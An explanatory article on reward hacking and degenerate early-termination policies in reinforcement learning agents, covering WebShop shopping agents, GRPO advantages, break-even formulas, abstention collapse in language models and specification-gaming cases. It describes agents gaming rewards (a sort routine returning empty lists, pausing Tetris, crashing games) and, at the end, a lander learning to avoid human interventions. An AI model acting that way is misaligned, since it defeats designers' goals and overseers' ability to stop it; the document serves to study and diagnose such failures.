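# Reward hacking and degenerate early-termination policies in reinforcement learning agents

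## Rewards, episodes and actions that end the task

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used this method to train an agent to shop in a simulated online store. When told to find white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, the agent searched once, opened one product and bought it, for a reward of 0.2 out of a possible 1. A person given the same instruction took eight actions and earned the full reward.

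An agent that behaves like this regardless of the instruction has learned an early-termination policy, meaning that it ends the task before doing it. Outside shopping, a phone agent can declare a task complete when it has hardly begun, and a browsing agent can declare a feasible task impossible. The two main explanations are that stopping yields more reward than finishing the task, or that finishing yields more but the agent fails too often to learn this. These problems need different fixes, and some vocabulary is needed to tell them apart.

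### A shopping task, step by step

WebShop holds 1.18 million products taken from Amazon and about 12,000 written instructions. The agent's *state* is a web page of one of four types: the search page, a list of results, a product page, or a page with further details of the product. On the search page, its only *action* is to type a query. On the other pages, it clicks a button, such as a product title, a size, "Back to search" or "Buy". The agent observes only part of the state, because the store scores a purchase against a list of attributes that the agent never sees. For example, it has to work out from the product's description whether a sneaker is waterproof.

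The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. In current systems it is usually a neural network that gives every available action a probability, and the agent draws one using those probabilities. An *episode* is one attempt at one instruction, from the first page until the attempt ends.

The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

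$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with $\gamma$ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting at such settings therefore favours quick endings only slightly. The person's eight-action purchase of the shades would have a return of about 0.93 at the first step, and the agent's three-action purchase would have a return of about 0.20. According to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, nearly all frameworks for training language models set $\gamma$ to 1, so a single reward at the end counts the same however long the episode was. The agent's hasty purchase therefore needs an explanation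 other than discounting.

### Learning from rewards that seldom come

A reward is *sparse* when it is zero almost everywhere and positive only on success. Until the first success, every attempt returns zero, so the learning method can't distinguish an attempt that went wrong at the last click from aimless clicking, and it has no signal to learn from. The first success can take a very long time. If an agent has an even chance of choosing correctly at each of eight steps, one attempt in 256 succeeds; with sixteen steps, it is one in 65,536. Yang and colleagues make the same point about chains of reasoning, where the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a feedback loop that can arise in tasks with many turns, where rare rewards give uninformative updates, the agent therefore keeps making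 poor attempts, and rewards become rarer still.

WebShop is a milder case. *TurnOPD* (2026) describes an environment in which only the final "Buy Now" action carries reward, but the size of the reward depends on how closely the product matches the requested type, attributes, options and price. An agent can therefore learn something from a bad purchase, but it also earns some reward for making one and none for an unfinished search. Yang and colleagues see the same tension in reward design generally, where each component added to guide learning gives the policy something else to exploit, and sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they give it so little to work with.

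In *policy-gradient* methods, the agent plays out some episodes with its current policy. The method then adjusts the network so that each action the agent took becomes more likely in that state, in proportion to the return that followed. If every purchase earns between 0.2 and 1, the method reinforces even the worst purchase, though less than the best. Most versions therefore subtract a baseline from the return, which is an estimate of the return to expect from that state. The difference is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action did than expected. The method makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

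Estimating the baseline usually takes a second learned function. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method common in the training of language models, avoids this by comparing attempts with each other. It samples several outputs for one prompt, scores each, and computes the advantage of output $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of four attempts at an instruction succeeds, the rewards are {1, 0, 0, 0}, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the standard form of GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, so useless clicks in the successful attempt get the same 1.73 as useful ones. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on the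 convention used for the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. The signs, which determine whether GRPO reinforces or discourages an attempt, stay the same.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the group. If one of the four instead makes a hasty purchase worth 0.2, the rewards are {0.2, 0, 0, 0}. The mean is 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.087, and the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a poor purchase among failures gets the same advantage as a perfect one would. The hasty purchase is discouraged only when the same group includes a full success. In {1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2}, for example, the three hasty purchases each get −0.58. GRPO may therefore reinforce or discourage an early ending with the same reward,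 depending on how often the agent completes the real task.

One remedy is to leave out the division. The hasty purchase among failures would then get 0.15 and a perfect one 0.75. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a proposal of this kind, intended to remove a bias towards questions whose answers vary little in correctness. The drawback is that it also gives less weight to questions the model nearly always gets wrong, where the few correct answers may be the most valuable to learn from.

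### Who or what ends the episode

A *terminating action* is one that the agent uses to end the episode. In WebShop this is "Buy", and the button exists only on a product page, so the shortest possible purchase is to search, open a product page and buy. The agent with the blackout shades did this. Many other environments have no such minimum. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), which tests how phone agents recover from failures, two actions end the episode: "answer" returns a text, and "status" declares the task either complete or infeasible. The web agents in *SynWeaver* (2026) have a "stop" action for when a task is infeasible or they are stalled, and a separate final action for submitting the answer. *SkillAny* (2026) gives its agents an action for reporting to the user that an instruction is infeasible. Elsewhere the action may be called "complete" or "terminate". Most of these actions, other than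 "Buy", are statements about the task, and the reward can be given with or without checking that the statement is true.

A language model has a terminating action even without a website, because its response ends when it produces the end-of-text token. Yang and colleagues contrast this with classic reinforcement learning, where the environment typically determines when an episode ends. With a language model, the policy determines the length of the episode, and training can change it.

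*Forced termination* is an ending that the environment imposes under the rules of the task, such as when a walking robot falls over. *Truncation* occurs when something outside the task, normally a time limit, cuts off an episode that could have continued. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used software interface between agents and environments, distinguishes the two by whether the ending is part of the task's definition. Success, failure and falls are part of the definition. A time limit is part of it only if the task itself has a deadline, in which case the agent's observations should include the time remaining.

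WebShop experiments also limit the number of steps, to 15 in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026). An agent that is still comparing products at that point earns nothing because it hasn't bought anything, so it scores lower than an agent that quickly bought a partly suitable product.

The distinction also matters inside the learning algorithm. Many methods estimate a state's value from the estimated value of the next state, which is called *bootstrapping*. After a true ending, the correct future value is zero. After truncation, the task would have continued, and *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that the algorithm should still count the estimated future value. An algorithm that treats truncation as a true ending will learn that standing in front of the right product at step 15 is worthless. This mistake used to be common. Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, long gave a single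 "done" signal for both cases. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, Gym's developers checked the top four search results for tutorials on one popular algorithm in July 2022 and found that only one handled the difference correctly. GRPO has no learned value function and does not bootstrap, so it avoids this error, but a truncated attempt still enters the group with whatever reward it has collected.

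### Which early endings are reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the written reward while failing at what its designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It compares the written reward function (the proxy) with the true one, which captures what the designer wants. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if moving from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected return under the written reward while lowering it under the true reward.

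Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but whose written reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic therefore earns more written reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though cleaning those two rooms earns more true reward.

The shopping task has the same structure. One policy might always buy the first item, averaging 0.2 in partial credit without ever getting the right product. Another might search carefully, buy the right product in 15 of 100 attempts and run out of time in the rest, averaging 0.15. With partial credit, the first policy scores higher, but a customer who wants the right product or nothing would choose the second.

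Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one is indifferent between all policies. Almost any written reward is therefore hackable in this sense, though they stress that this is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. Their definition also doesn't establish how bad the resulting policy will be, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical threshold. It counts optimization of the written reward as hacking when the result earns less true reward than a base policy the designer already had. For a web agent, a natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning, which the designer would have done better to keep if it completed more tasks than the trained model.

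Some early endings are plainly reward hacking. If an agent earns reward for declaring a task complete and nobody checks whether it is, even a perfectly skilled agent gains nothing by doing the work. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) reports that when agents were trained to navigate screens over several turns, the reward rose quickly early in training while the average output became much shorter. The paper attributes this to a varied set of actions combined with a reward that depended mainly on the final turn, and describes the result as a loophole in the reward function.

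Other early endings are failures of exploration, in which the agent has never found the behaviour that is rewarded. If only verified success is rewarded, an agent that quits on the first page scores zero on both the written reward and the true one, so it is not exploiting the written reward. Murphy makes the same distinction, treating sparse reward as a difficulty that remains even when the reward function is correct.

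The hasty WebShop purchase falls between these cases. A perfect purchase earns a reward of 1, so an agent that can reliably make one has no reason to accept 0.2. But buying immediately may score best among the policies a weak agent can carry out. Both descriptions can be true because the formal definition is relative to a set of policies. The written reward misranks the policies within the agent's reach, and the agent stays among them because it has not explored further. Calling this reward hacking is defensible, but it can mislead a designer into rewriting a reward whose best policy was already the right one.

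An agent's behaviour alone often doesn't show whether its early stopping is degenerate. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested recent shopping agents in stores built to steer their choices. On its hard tasks, one version of GPT-5.6 failed 50 times, each time after buying an acceptable but inferior product from the first of 88 pages of results. This resembles the WebShop agent's behaviour, but the experiment involved no training, so it cannot show which reward, if any, produced it. *CAVEAT* also acknowledges that stopping after a few acceptable options is sensible when the first results are an unbiased sample. Stopping on the first page is also correct when the task is impossible and the agent reports that it is. The diagnosis depends on the reward for each way of ending the task and on how often the agent would succeed if it continued.

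## Calculate whether stopping pays

An agent with a terminating action faces a choice at every step. It can take the payoff for stopping now, or carry on and perhaps finish the task. Suppose that stopping pays $S$, success pays $R$ and failure pays $F$, and that the agent succeeds with probability $p$ if it carries on. If the rest of the task takes $n$ steps and each step costs $c$, carrying on is worth

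$$V = pR + (1-p)F - nc$$

when later rewards count in full. Stopping pays if $S$ is larger than $V$. Setting the two equal gives the break-even success rate, below which an agent earns more by stopping:

$$p^* = \frac{S - F + nc}{R - F}$$

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule for language models that can stop partway through a chain of reasoning. They add a stop token with a fixed reward to the model's vocabulary and show that the value of a state is linear in the probability of choosing that token. The best probability is therefore 0 or 1, and the best policy stops exactly when the expected value of continuing is below the reward for stopping. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0 and steps carry no penalty, the value of continuing is the probability of ending with a correct answer.

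Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure or stopping. An attempt takes ten steps, each with a penalty of 0.01, and the agent succeeds 5% of the time. Continuing has an expected return of 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the agent does better by stopping at once. The break-even success rate is 10%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would have an expected return of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 under the same reward function.

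With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the final payoff shrinks because it arrives on the last step, and the later step costs shrink too:

$$V = \gamma^{\,n-1}\,[\,pR + (1-p)F\,] - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma$ = 0.99 the example hardly changes. Continuing is still worth about −0.05 at a 5% success rate, the break-even rate rises to 10.5%, and the skilled agent's expected return is 0.73. At $\gamma$ = 0.9 the break-even rate is 16.8%, because discounting reduces the distant reward more than the earlier penalties.

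The formula assumes that failures take as long as successes. Davidov and colleagues cite evidence that incorrect chains of reasoning tend to be longer than correct ones, and when a web agent fails, it has often hit the time limit. If failed attempts in the example last 15 steps instead of 10, the break-even rate rises from 10% to 14.3%.

The formula also assumes that the agent finishes every attempt it starts, which can make continuing look worse than it is. Suppose the agent can tell after two steps whether its search has found the right product. The search finds it in 10% of attempts, and half of those succeed, so the overall success rate is still 5%. An agent that quits whenever the search fails earns an average of −0.02 + 0.10 × (0.50 − 0.08) = 0.022, which is better than stopping at once. Steps already taken don't affect whether it is worth continuing. After six steps, with four to go,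 the break-even success rate for the rest of the original task is only 4%.

### Which rewards make stopping pay

The table applies the undiscounted formula to several reward schemes in which success pays 1.

| Reward scheme | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing for failing or stopping, free steps | 0% |
| The same, with ten steps at 0.01 each | 10% |
| Stopping pays 0.2, free steps | 20% |
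| Failure costs 1, free steps | 50% |
| Failure costs 1, ten steps at 0.01 each | 55% |
| Failure costs 4.5, free steps | 82% |

The rows with a penalty for failure follow a rule that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ and abstaining earns 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability $p$ of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *TIAR* (2026) works out the common case of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. The expected reward for an attempt is then $2p - 1$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%.

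The first row shows that under a pure 0-or-1 reward, stopping early never gives a higher return than continuing, because stopping gives 0 and continuing gives at least 0. Discounting alone doesn't change this, since it shrinks the final reward without making it negative.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in training. Two small language models were trained to answer factual questions, with "I don't know" as a permitted response and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstentions fell from 6.0% of questions to zero for the Llama model and from 32.5% to zero for the Qwen model. Correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3% for Llama and from 23.0% to 37.0% for Qwen. However, the models also guessed when they lacked the answer, because the reward treated an honest "I don't know" like an error.

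Agents can still stop early under a pure 0-or-1 reward, even though the payoff doesn't favor stopping. Until the first success, the reward gives no signal, so other influences shape the policy. For example, training on other tasks changes the same network, and the reward does nothing to correct an agent that stopped early from the start. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) shows a related failure in a method for continuous control. On a very simple deterministic task with a sparse reward, learning can settle at a fixed point with a poor solution.

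### Wrong reward or too little skill

To diagnose an early-termination policy, a designer can compare the break-even success rate with the agent's own rate and the rate a skilled agent could reach.

If the break-even rate is higher than both, the reward is wrong. Raising the step penalty in the ten-step example from 0.01 to 0.1 has this effect. The total penalty for an attempt is then 1.00, which equals the maximum reward for success. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time loses 0.10 on average by trying, so more training would only make it better at stopping.

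If the break-even rate lies between the two, the agent has too little skill. This is true of the original example, where the break-even rate of 10% lies between 5% and 90%. It is also true of the shopping agent, which finds the right product in 15 of 100 attempts. A hasty purchase earns it 0.2, so searching breaks even only at 20 successes in 100. In such cases, the designer can leave the reward alone and raise the success rate, for instance with demonstrations.

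If the break-even rate is below both, stopping doesn't pay even now, and the cause lies in exploration, drift or the learning algorithm.

The skilled agent's success rate is the hard number to get, but a person's or a stronger model's results can stand in for it. An average success rate can also mislead when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and stopping scores 0, and an agent succeeds on 90% of the easy half of its tasks and none of the hard half. Its average success rate is 45%, below the break-even rate of 50%. Attempting everything is worth −0.10 per task and stopping everywhere is worth 0, but attempting only the easy tasks is worth 0.40. The agent already has the skill to do this, but it needs a way to tell the easy tasks from the hard ones.

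### How an agent gets locked into stopping

An agent that stops because it lacks skill may keep stopping, because it collects fewer of the successes it would learn from. If it succeeds in 5% of its attempts, it sees on average one success in 20 episodes when it always attempts the task, but only one in 400 when it attempts the task in one episode out of 20. Even a small probability of stopping has a large effect when the terminating action is available at every step. An agent that stops with probability 10% at each of ten steps reaches the end in only 35% of episodes.

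GRPO can start this process because it reinforces stopping when the other attempts in the group fail, just as it reinforces a hasty purchase in such a group. If one of four attempts at the ten-step example stops at once and the other three fail, the rewards are {0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1}, and stopping gets an advantage of 1.73. If one of those three succeeds instead, it gets a reward of 0.9, and the advantage of stopping falls to −0.42. At a 5% success rate, all three fail 86% of the time, so GRPO reinforces stopping in most such groups.

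Gao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained the same two models with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Of the groups from which the models could learn about abstaining, the most common type contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always gets a positive advantage in such groups. After training, the Llama model abstained on 53.6% of questions and the Qwen model on 83.0%. Their rates of correct answers fell to 34.9% and 11.9%, respectively, both lower than before training. In a run with a batch size of 64, abstention reached 100%, so GRPO had no reward differences to learn from.

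Much of this abstaining was worthwhile under the written reward. With wrong answers subtracted from correct ones, the Llama model scores 23.4 points per 100 questions, compared with 12.6 for the version trained on the 0-or-1 reward. But Gao and colleagues' two-stage method, which holds back most of the pressure to abstain until the model has practised answering, scored 26.0 with less abstaining, so the first Llama model could have scored higher. For Qwen, the same comparison favours the model that abstained more, by 6.8 to 2.1. The run that reached 100% abstention is the clearest case of lock-in, since it earned zero and could not improve.

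*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separated lock-in from lack of skill more cleanly. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything lost points on average. The model's first token was either an answer marker or a refusal, and a refusal ended the episode. On 500 held-out questions that the model answered well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer the same questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

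The hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed only the reward signal from the hard questions in a control run, the median stayed at 1.000. In their theory, a policy with a separate setting for every question would learn to answer the easy ones and refuse the rest, but a network that decides all of them through one shared, bounded signal lowers its answer rate everywhere. Training reward rises towards zero as this happens, because a refusal scores higher than a wrong answer, so the collapse looks like improvement on the training curve.

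Once the answer rate is low, training does little to raise it. In policy-gradient training, the reward gradient on the decision to answer is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 at $q$ = 0.5 but only 0.00002 at $q$ = 0.00002, roughly where the smaller model ended up. Many designers rely on a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the starting model, to prevent such collapses. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's gradient on this decision contains the same factor, so it shrinks along with the reward gradient.

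The lock-in can end. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed by step 10, stayed near a 0.0001 answer rate for about 6,000 steps, and recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Few designers would keep training that long without seeing improvement. Both models come from one family and answered short factual questions from a mixture built to meet the theory's conditions, so the time scale may not carry over to web agents.

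Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can shift the break-even rate. When answers are so rare that a group of $G$ attempts contains at most one, that answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training then encourages answering whenever the success rate is above 50%, even if a penalty of 4.5 was meant to set the threshold at 82%. The formula for $p^*$ gives the best policy under the written reward, but the learning algorithm may train the agent toward a different one.

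### The pendulum that learns to fall

An agent can also get stuck when it has plenty of data. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) studies a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The penalty at each step is the square of the pendulum's angle from upright plus the square of the motor's torque. The policy sets the torque to $\theta$ times the angle. Because $\theta$ is the only parameter, the paper can plot the average penalty of every policy.

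The best policy, with $\theta$ at about −0.1, pushes gently against the lean and keeps the pendulum upright. Without forced termination, there is a false optimum near $\theta$ = 0, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs down. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare this to a simulated humanoid that lies on the ground to save effort.

They then ended each episode once the angle passed 2.0 radians, about 115 degrees. Researchers often do this to save training time on attempts that have already failed. Because the objective was to minimize costs, ending episodes early created a new local optimum at $\theta$ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning and brings it down as fast as it can. Each step costs at most about 5 until the pendulum passes the limit, and then the costs end. A slightly weaker push makes the fall slower and the total cost higher,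 so an algorithm that improves the policy through small changes stays at this optimum.

Balancing incurs almost no penalty per step, so it still beats falling, and the pendulum agent's problem is too little skill. Unlike with the refusing language model, better data would not help, because every policy's penalty is already known. Balancing is the best policy under this reward, but it is hard to reach from some starting points because the policies between falling and balancing are worse than either. Hämäläinen and colleagues found that the local optimum disappeared when they added a bonus for every step the pendulum stayed up, or turned the penalties into positive rewards. Forced termination then helped, because it also removed the false optimum of hanging down.

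### Early endings in games

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player earns points by eating birdseed while being chased by a coyote. *Trial without Error* (2017), by Saunders and colleagues, describes agents that learned to die at a precise moment on level 1 so that they would repeat part of it. They earned more points there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum that would never trap a human player. The agents lacked skill at level 2, and an agent that had mastered it would earn more by going on.

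ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a newsletter account of a Chinese article, describes a Chinese game in which a wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock and lost 0.1 for every second. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf had learned to run straight into a rock. A failed chase loses more points than a crash only if it lasts over ten seconds. A 20-second chase breaks even with crashing if the wolf has a 10% chance of catching a sheep, since a 10% chance of 10 points minus 2 points for time comes to −1, the same as the crash. One of the designers blamed too little training, and with more training the wolf learned to catch sheep. This is good evidence that the wolf crashed because it lacked skill, though the account is second-hand.

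Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind maintain a list of such cases, *Specification Gaming Examples*, which had about 60 entries when DeepMind (2020) described it. The list also covers evolutionary search and planning programs, to which the same comparison of payoffs applies. In several entries, the reward was plainly wrong. One program had to repair a sorting routine so that its output was in sorted order, and it made the routine always return an empty list. This earned full marks, so the break-even rate was 100%. In a strategy game, an evolutionary process was more likely to discard programs that lost, and some evolved ways to crash the game. Even a program that wins 90% of its games gains by crashing, because it still risks elimination in the rest.

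Another program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Skill can postpone a loss, but pausing just before one is better than losing for any player, so this behavior also suggests that the reward is the problem. In Bubble Bobble, the same program died on purpose because the game then moved it to another place on the screen. If losing a life reduces the total reward less than walking there would, dying is the better choice even for a skilled player.

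The entry for the board game Go is harder to classify because the list doesn't include the reward used. A reimplementation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to pass forever when passing was an allowed move. If it was rewarded only for winning, a strong player would have had no reason to keep passing, so the program kept passing because it played badly. Training it for longer under the same reward would test this, as it did for the wolf.

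## Set step rewards and the value of the end state

The wolf that ran into rocks lost 0.1 points per second. If it had gained 0.1 points per second instead, it would have had a reason to avoid anything that ended the episode. The sign of a step reward gives an agent an incentive to make episodes longer or shorter. The strength of this incentive depends on what the agent gets after the episode ends, which designers often leave at zero by default.

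### Two tasks with three states

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, that isolate this effect. Each has three states. Every action in state 0 leads to state 1. In state 1, the agent can return to state 0 or move to state 2, which ends the episode. If it never moves to state 2, the episode ends after ten steps. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−.

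The fastest exit takes two steps. In EarlyTerm+, leaving as fast as possible gives a return of 2 and staying gives 10, so the best policy moves back and forth between states 0 and 1. In EarlyTerm−, leaving gives −2 and staying gives −10, so the best policy leaves. Subtracting 2 from every reward turns the first task into the second and reverses the best policy, because it lowers the return of a two-step episode by 4 and that of a ten-step episode by 20.

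The reversal also depends on the end state giving no reward. The table shows what would happen if the end state kept giving the step reward until step ten.

| Task | End state pays | Leave after 2 steps | Stay for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyTerm+ | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| EarlyTerm+ | +1 per remaining step | 10 | 10 |
| EarlyTerm− | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| EarlyTerm− | −1 per remaining step | −10 | −10 |

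If the end state also receives the constant, the constant adds the same total to every policy's return and doesn't affect which policy is best. But if the end state is worth zero, ending the episode is attractive when step rewards are negative and unattractive when they are positive.

*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) reports the same reversal in trained agents, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 500 steps. With +1 per step, episodes grew to the full 500 steps when the end state was worth zero, and a non-zero end value cut them to almost zero steps. With −1 per step, a zero end value kept episodes under 100 steps, and a non-zero value lengthened them to about 500. At this discount, an endless run of +1 rewards is worth 100, so ending the episode is best only if the end state is worth more than 100. With −1 rewards, continuing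 is best only if the end state is worth less than −100.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the extreme case, an agent whose rewards are all negative except for a zero at shutdown. The agent shuts itself down immediately if it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful. A web agent that is penalized for each step but not for quitting has the same incentive to stop immediately until its success rate passes the break-even rate.

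### Learned rewards and the absorbing state

A designer who writes a reward by hand can see its sign. In *adversarial imitation learning*, the algorithm instead learns the reward from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent earns more reward for steps that look like the expert's.

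*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the usual formulas for this reward favor a particular episode length. Two common choices are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive. Both rise with $D$, so both encourage imitation, but the algorithms implicitly give the end state a reward of zero. The agent therefore has an incentive to prolong the episode under the first formula and to end it early under the second.

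Their example of the first problem has a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from start to middle to goal in two steps. A looping agent goes back from middle to start once before reaching the goal, so it takes four steps. The move from start to middle makes up half of the steps in both paths, so a fully trained discriminator gives it a $D$ of 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so its $D$ is 2/3. The expert never moves backwards, so that step gets no reward.

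With natural logarithms, the rewards for the three moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 1.78 and the loop has a return of 2.44, so the agent does better by looping than by copying the expert exactly. Kostrikov and colleagues calculate that the loop has the higher return unless the first move's reward is less than about 2% of the reward for the expert's final move, and here it is 63%.

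The formula $\log D$ fails in the opposite kind of task, where the agent should survive as long as possible. A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so $D$ is low and the reward is negative. At a $D$ of 0.1, each step earns −2.2, and agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

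A biased reward can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, with a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5. The resulting constant positive reward encouraged the robot to stay upright, which Hopper's task also rewards. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions. The same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible.

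Their repair gives the end state a learned reward. After a true ending, the agent enters an *absorbing state*, which leads only back to itself. Standard methods fix its reward at zero, but here the discriminator judges it like any other state. If the final step earns $r_T$ and each step in the absorbing state earns $r_{\text{abs}}$, the return from the final step becomes

$$G_T = r_T + \gamma r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^3 r_{\text{abs}} + \dots$$

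Kostrikov and colleagues add a number to each observation, 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and append the absorbing state to both the expert's and the agent's episodes. If the expert finishes its task but the agent delays finishing, the discriminator learns to associate the absorbing state with the expert, and reaching it becomes valuable. If the agent keeps falling over and the expert doesn't, the discriminator associates the absorbing state with the agent, and the state loses value. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere now gives a reward of 0.69 per step both before and after the episode ends. Every policy therefore receives 69 in total, and the agent no longer gets a bonus just for surviving. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks from noisy human demonstrations.

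The repair makes training more complicated. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the repair turns a task with finite episodes into an infinite one and needs extra code around each environment. The rewards after the ending sum to $\gamma r_{\text{abs}}/(1-\gamma)$, but Kostrikov and colleagues found training much less stable when they used this formula directly. The method also needs demonstrations that show how the expert's episodes end. Without them, the designer has to set the value of each ending by hand.

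Freire and colleagues used EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− to check three existing implementations of GAIL, an imitation learning method, for this bias. They ran each with 15 random seeds. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. Testing on only one of the tasks would have made a biased implementation look good.

A different method learns rewards from comparisons between clips of behavior. It learned nothing here because it compared clips of equal length, which always have equal rewards in these tasks. Whether a run succeeded therefore depended on the network's random starting values.

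### Truncation does not reach the end state

Kostrikov and colleagues add the absorbing state only after a true ending. An episode that runs into a training time limit has not reached one, and its last state keeps whatever future value it had. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* states the rule as a target $y$ for the value estimate, where $s'$ is the next state and $\hat{v}$ its estimated value:

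$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true ending} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Suppose each step gives a reward of +1 and the agent could go on forever, so every state is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. At the time limit, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but an algorithm that treats the cutoff as a terminal state uses a target of 1. If the reward is −1 per step, the correct target is −100 and the incorrect one is −1, so states where time tends to run out look like an escape from the penalties.

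With the correct rule, Hopper learned from 200-step episodes to keep hopping for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements on other simulated robots, especially two that easily reach the time limit.

When a deadline is part of the task, the value after the deadline is zero and the agent needs to observe the time remaining. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* shows this in a small grid where episodes last three steps, each move has a penalty of 1, and the two goals give rewards of 20 and 50. An agent that could observe the remaining time learned to stand still when it was too far from either goal. An agent that couldn't kept moving towards the nearest goal and took penalties for moves that could not get it there in time.

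Giving up was the right decision for the first agent. A shopping agent with a hard limit of 15 steps has a similar problem. If its observations included a step counter, it could learn to wait until the limit is close before settling for the best product it has found.

People also cut episodes short. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) trains a simulated lunar lander with an emergency stop that a simulated expert triggers when the lander does something unacceptable. The method starts from an existing policy, adds a reward of −1 for each intervention and penalizes the agent for straying from the starting policy.

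In one test, the added reward was zero throughout, but each intervention was recorded as a termination. Training should have left the policy unchanged, but the lander learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed.

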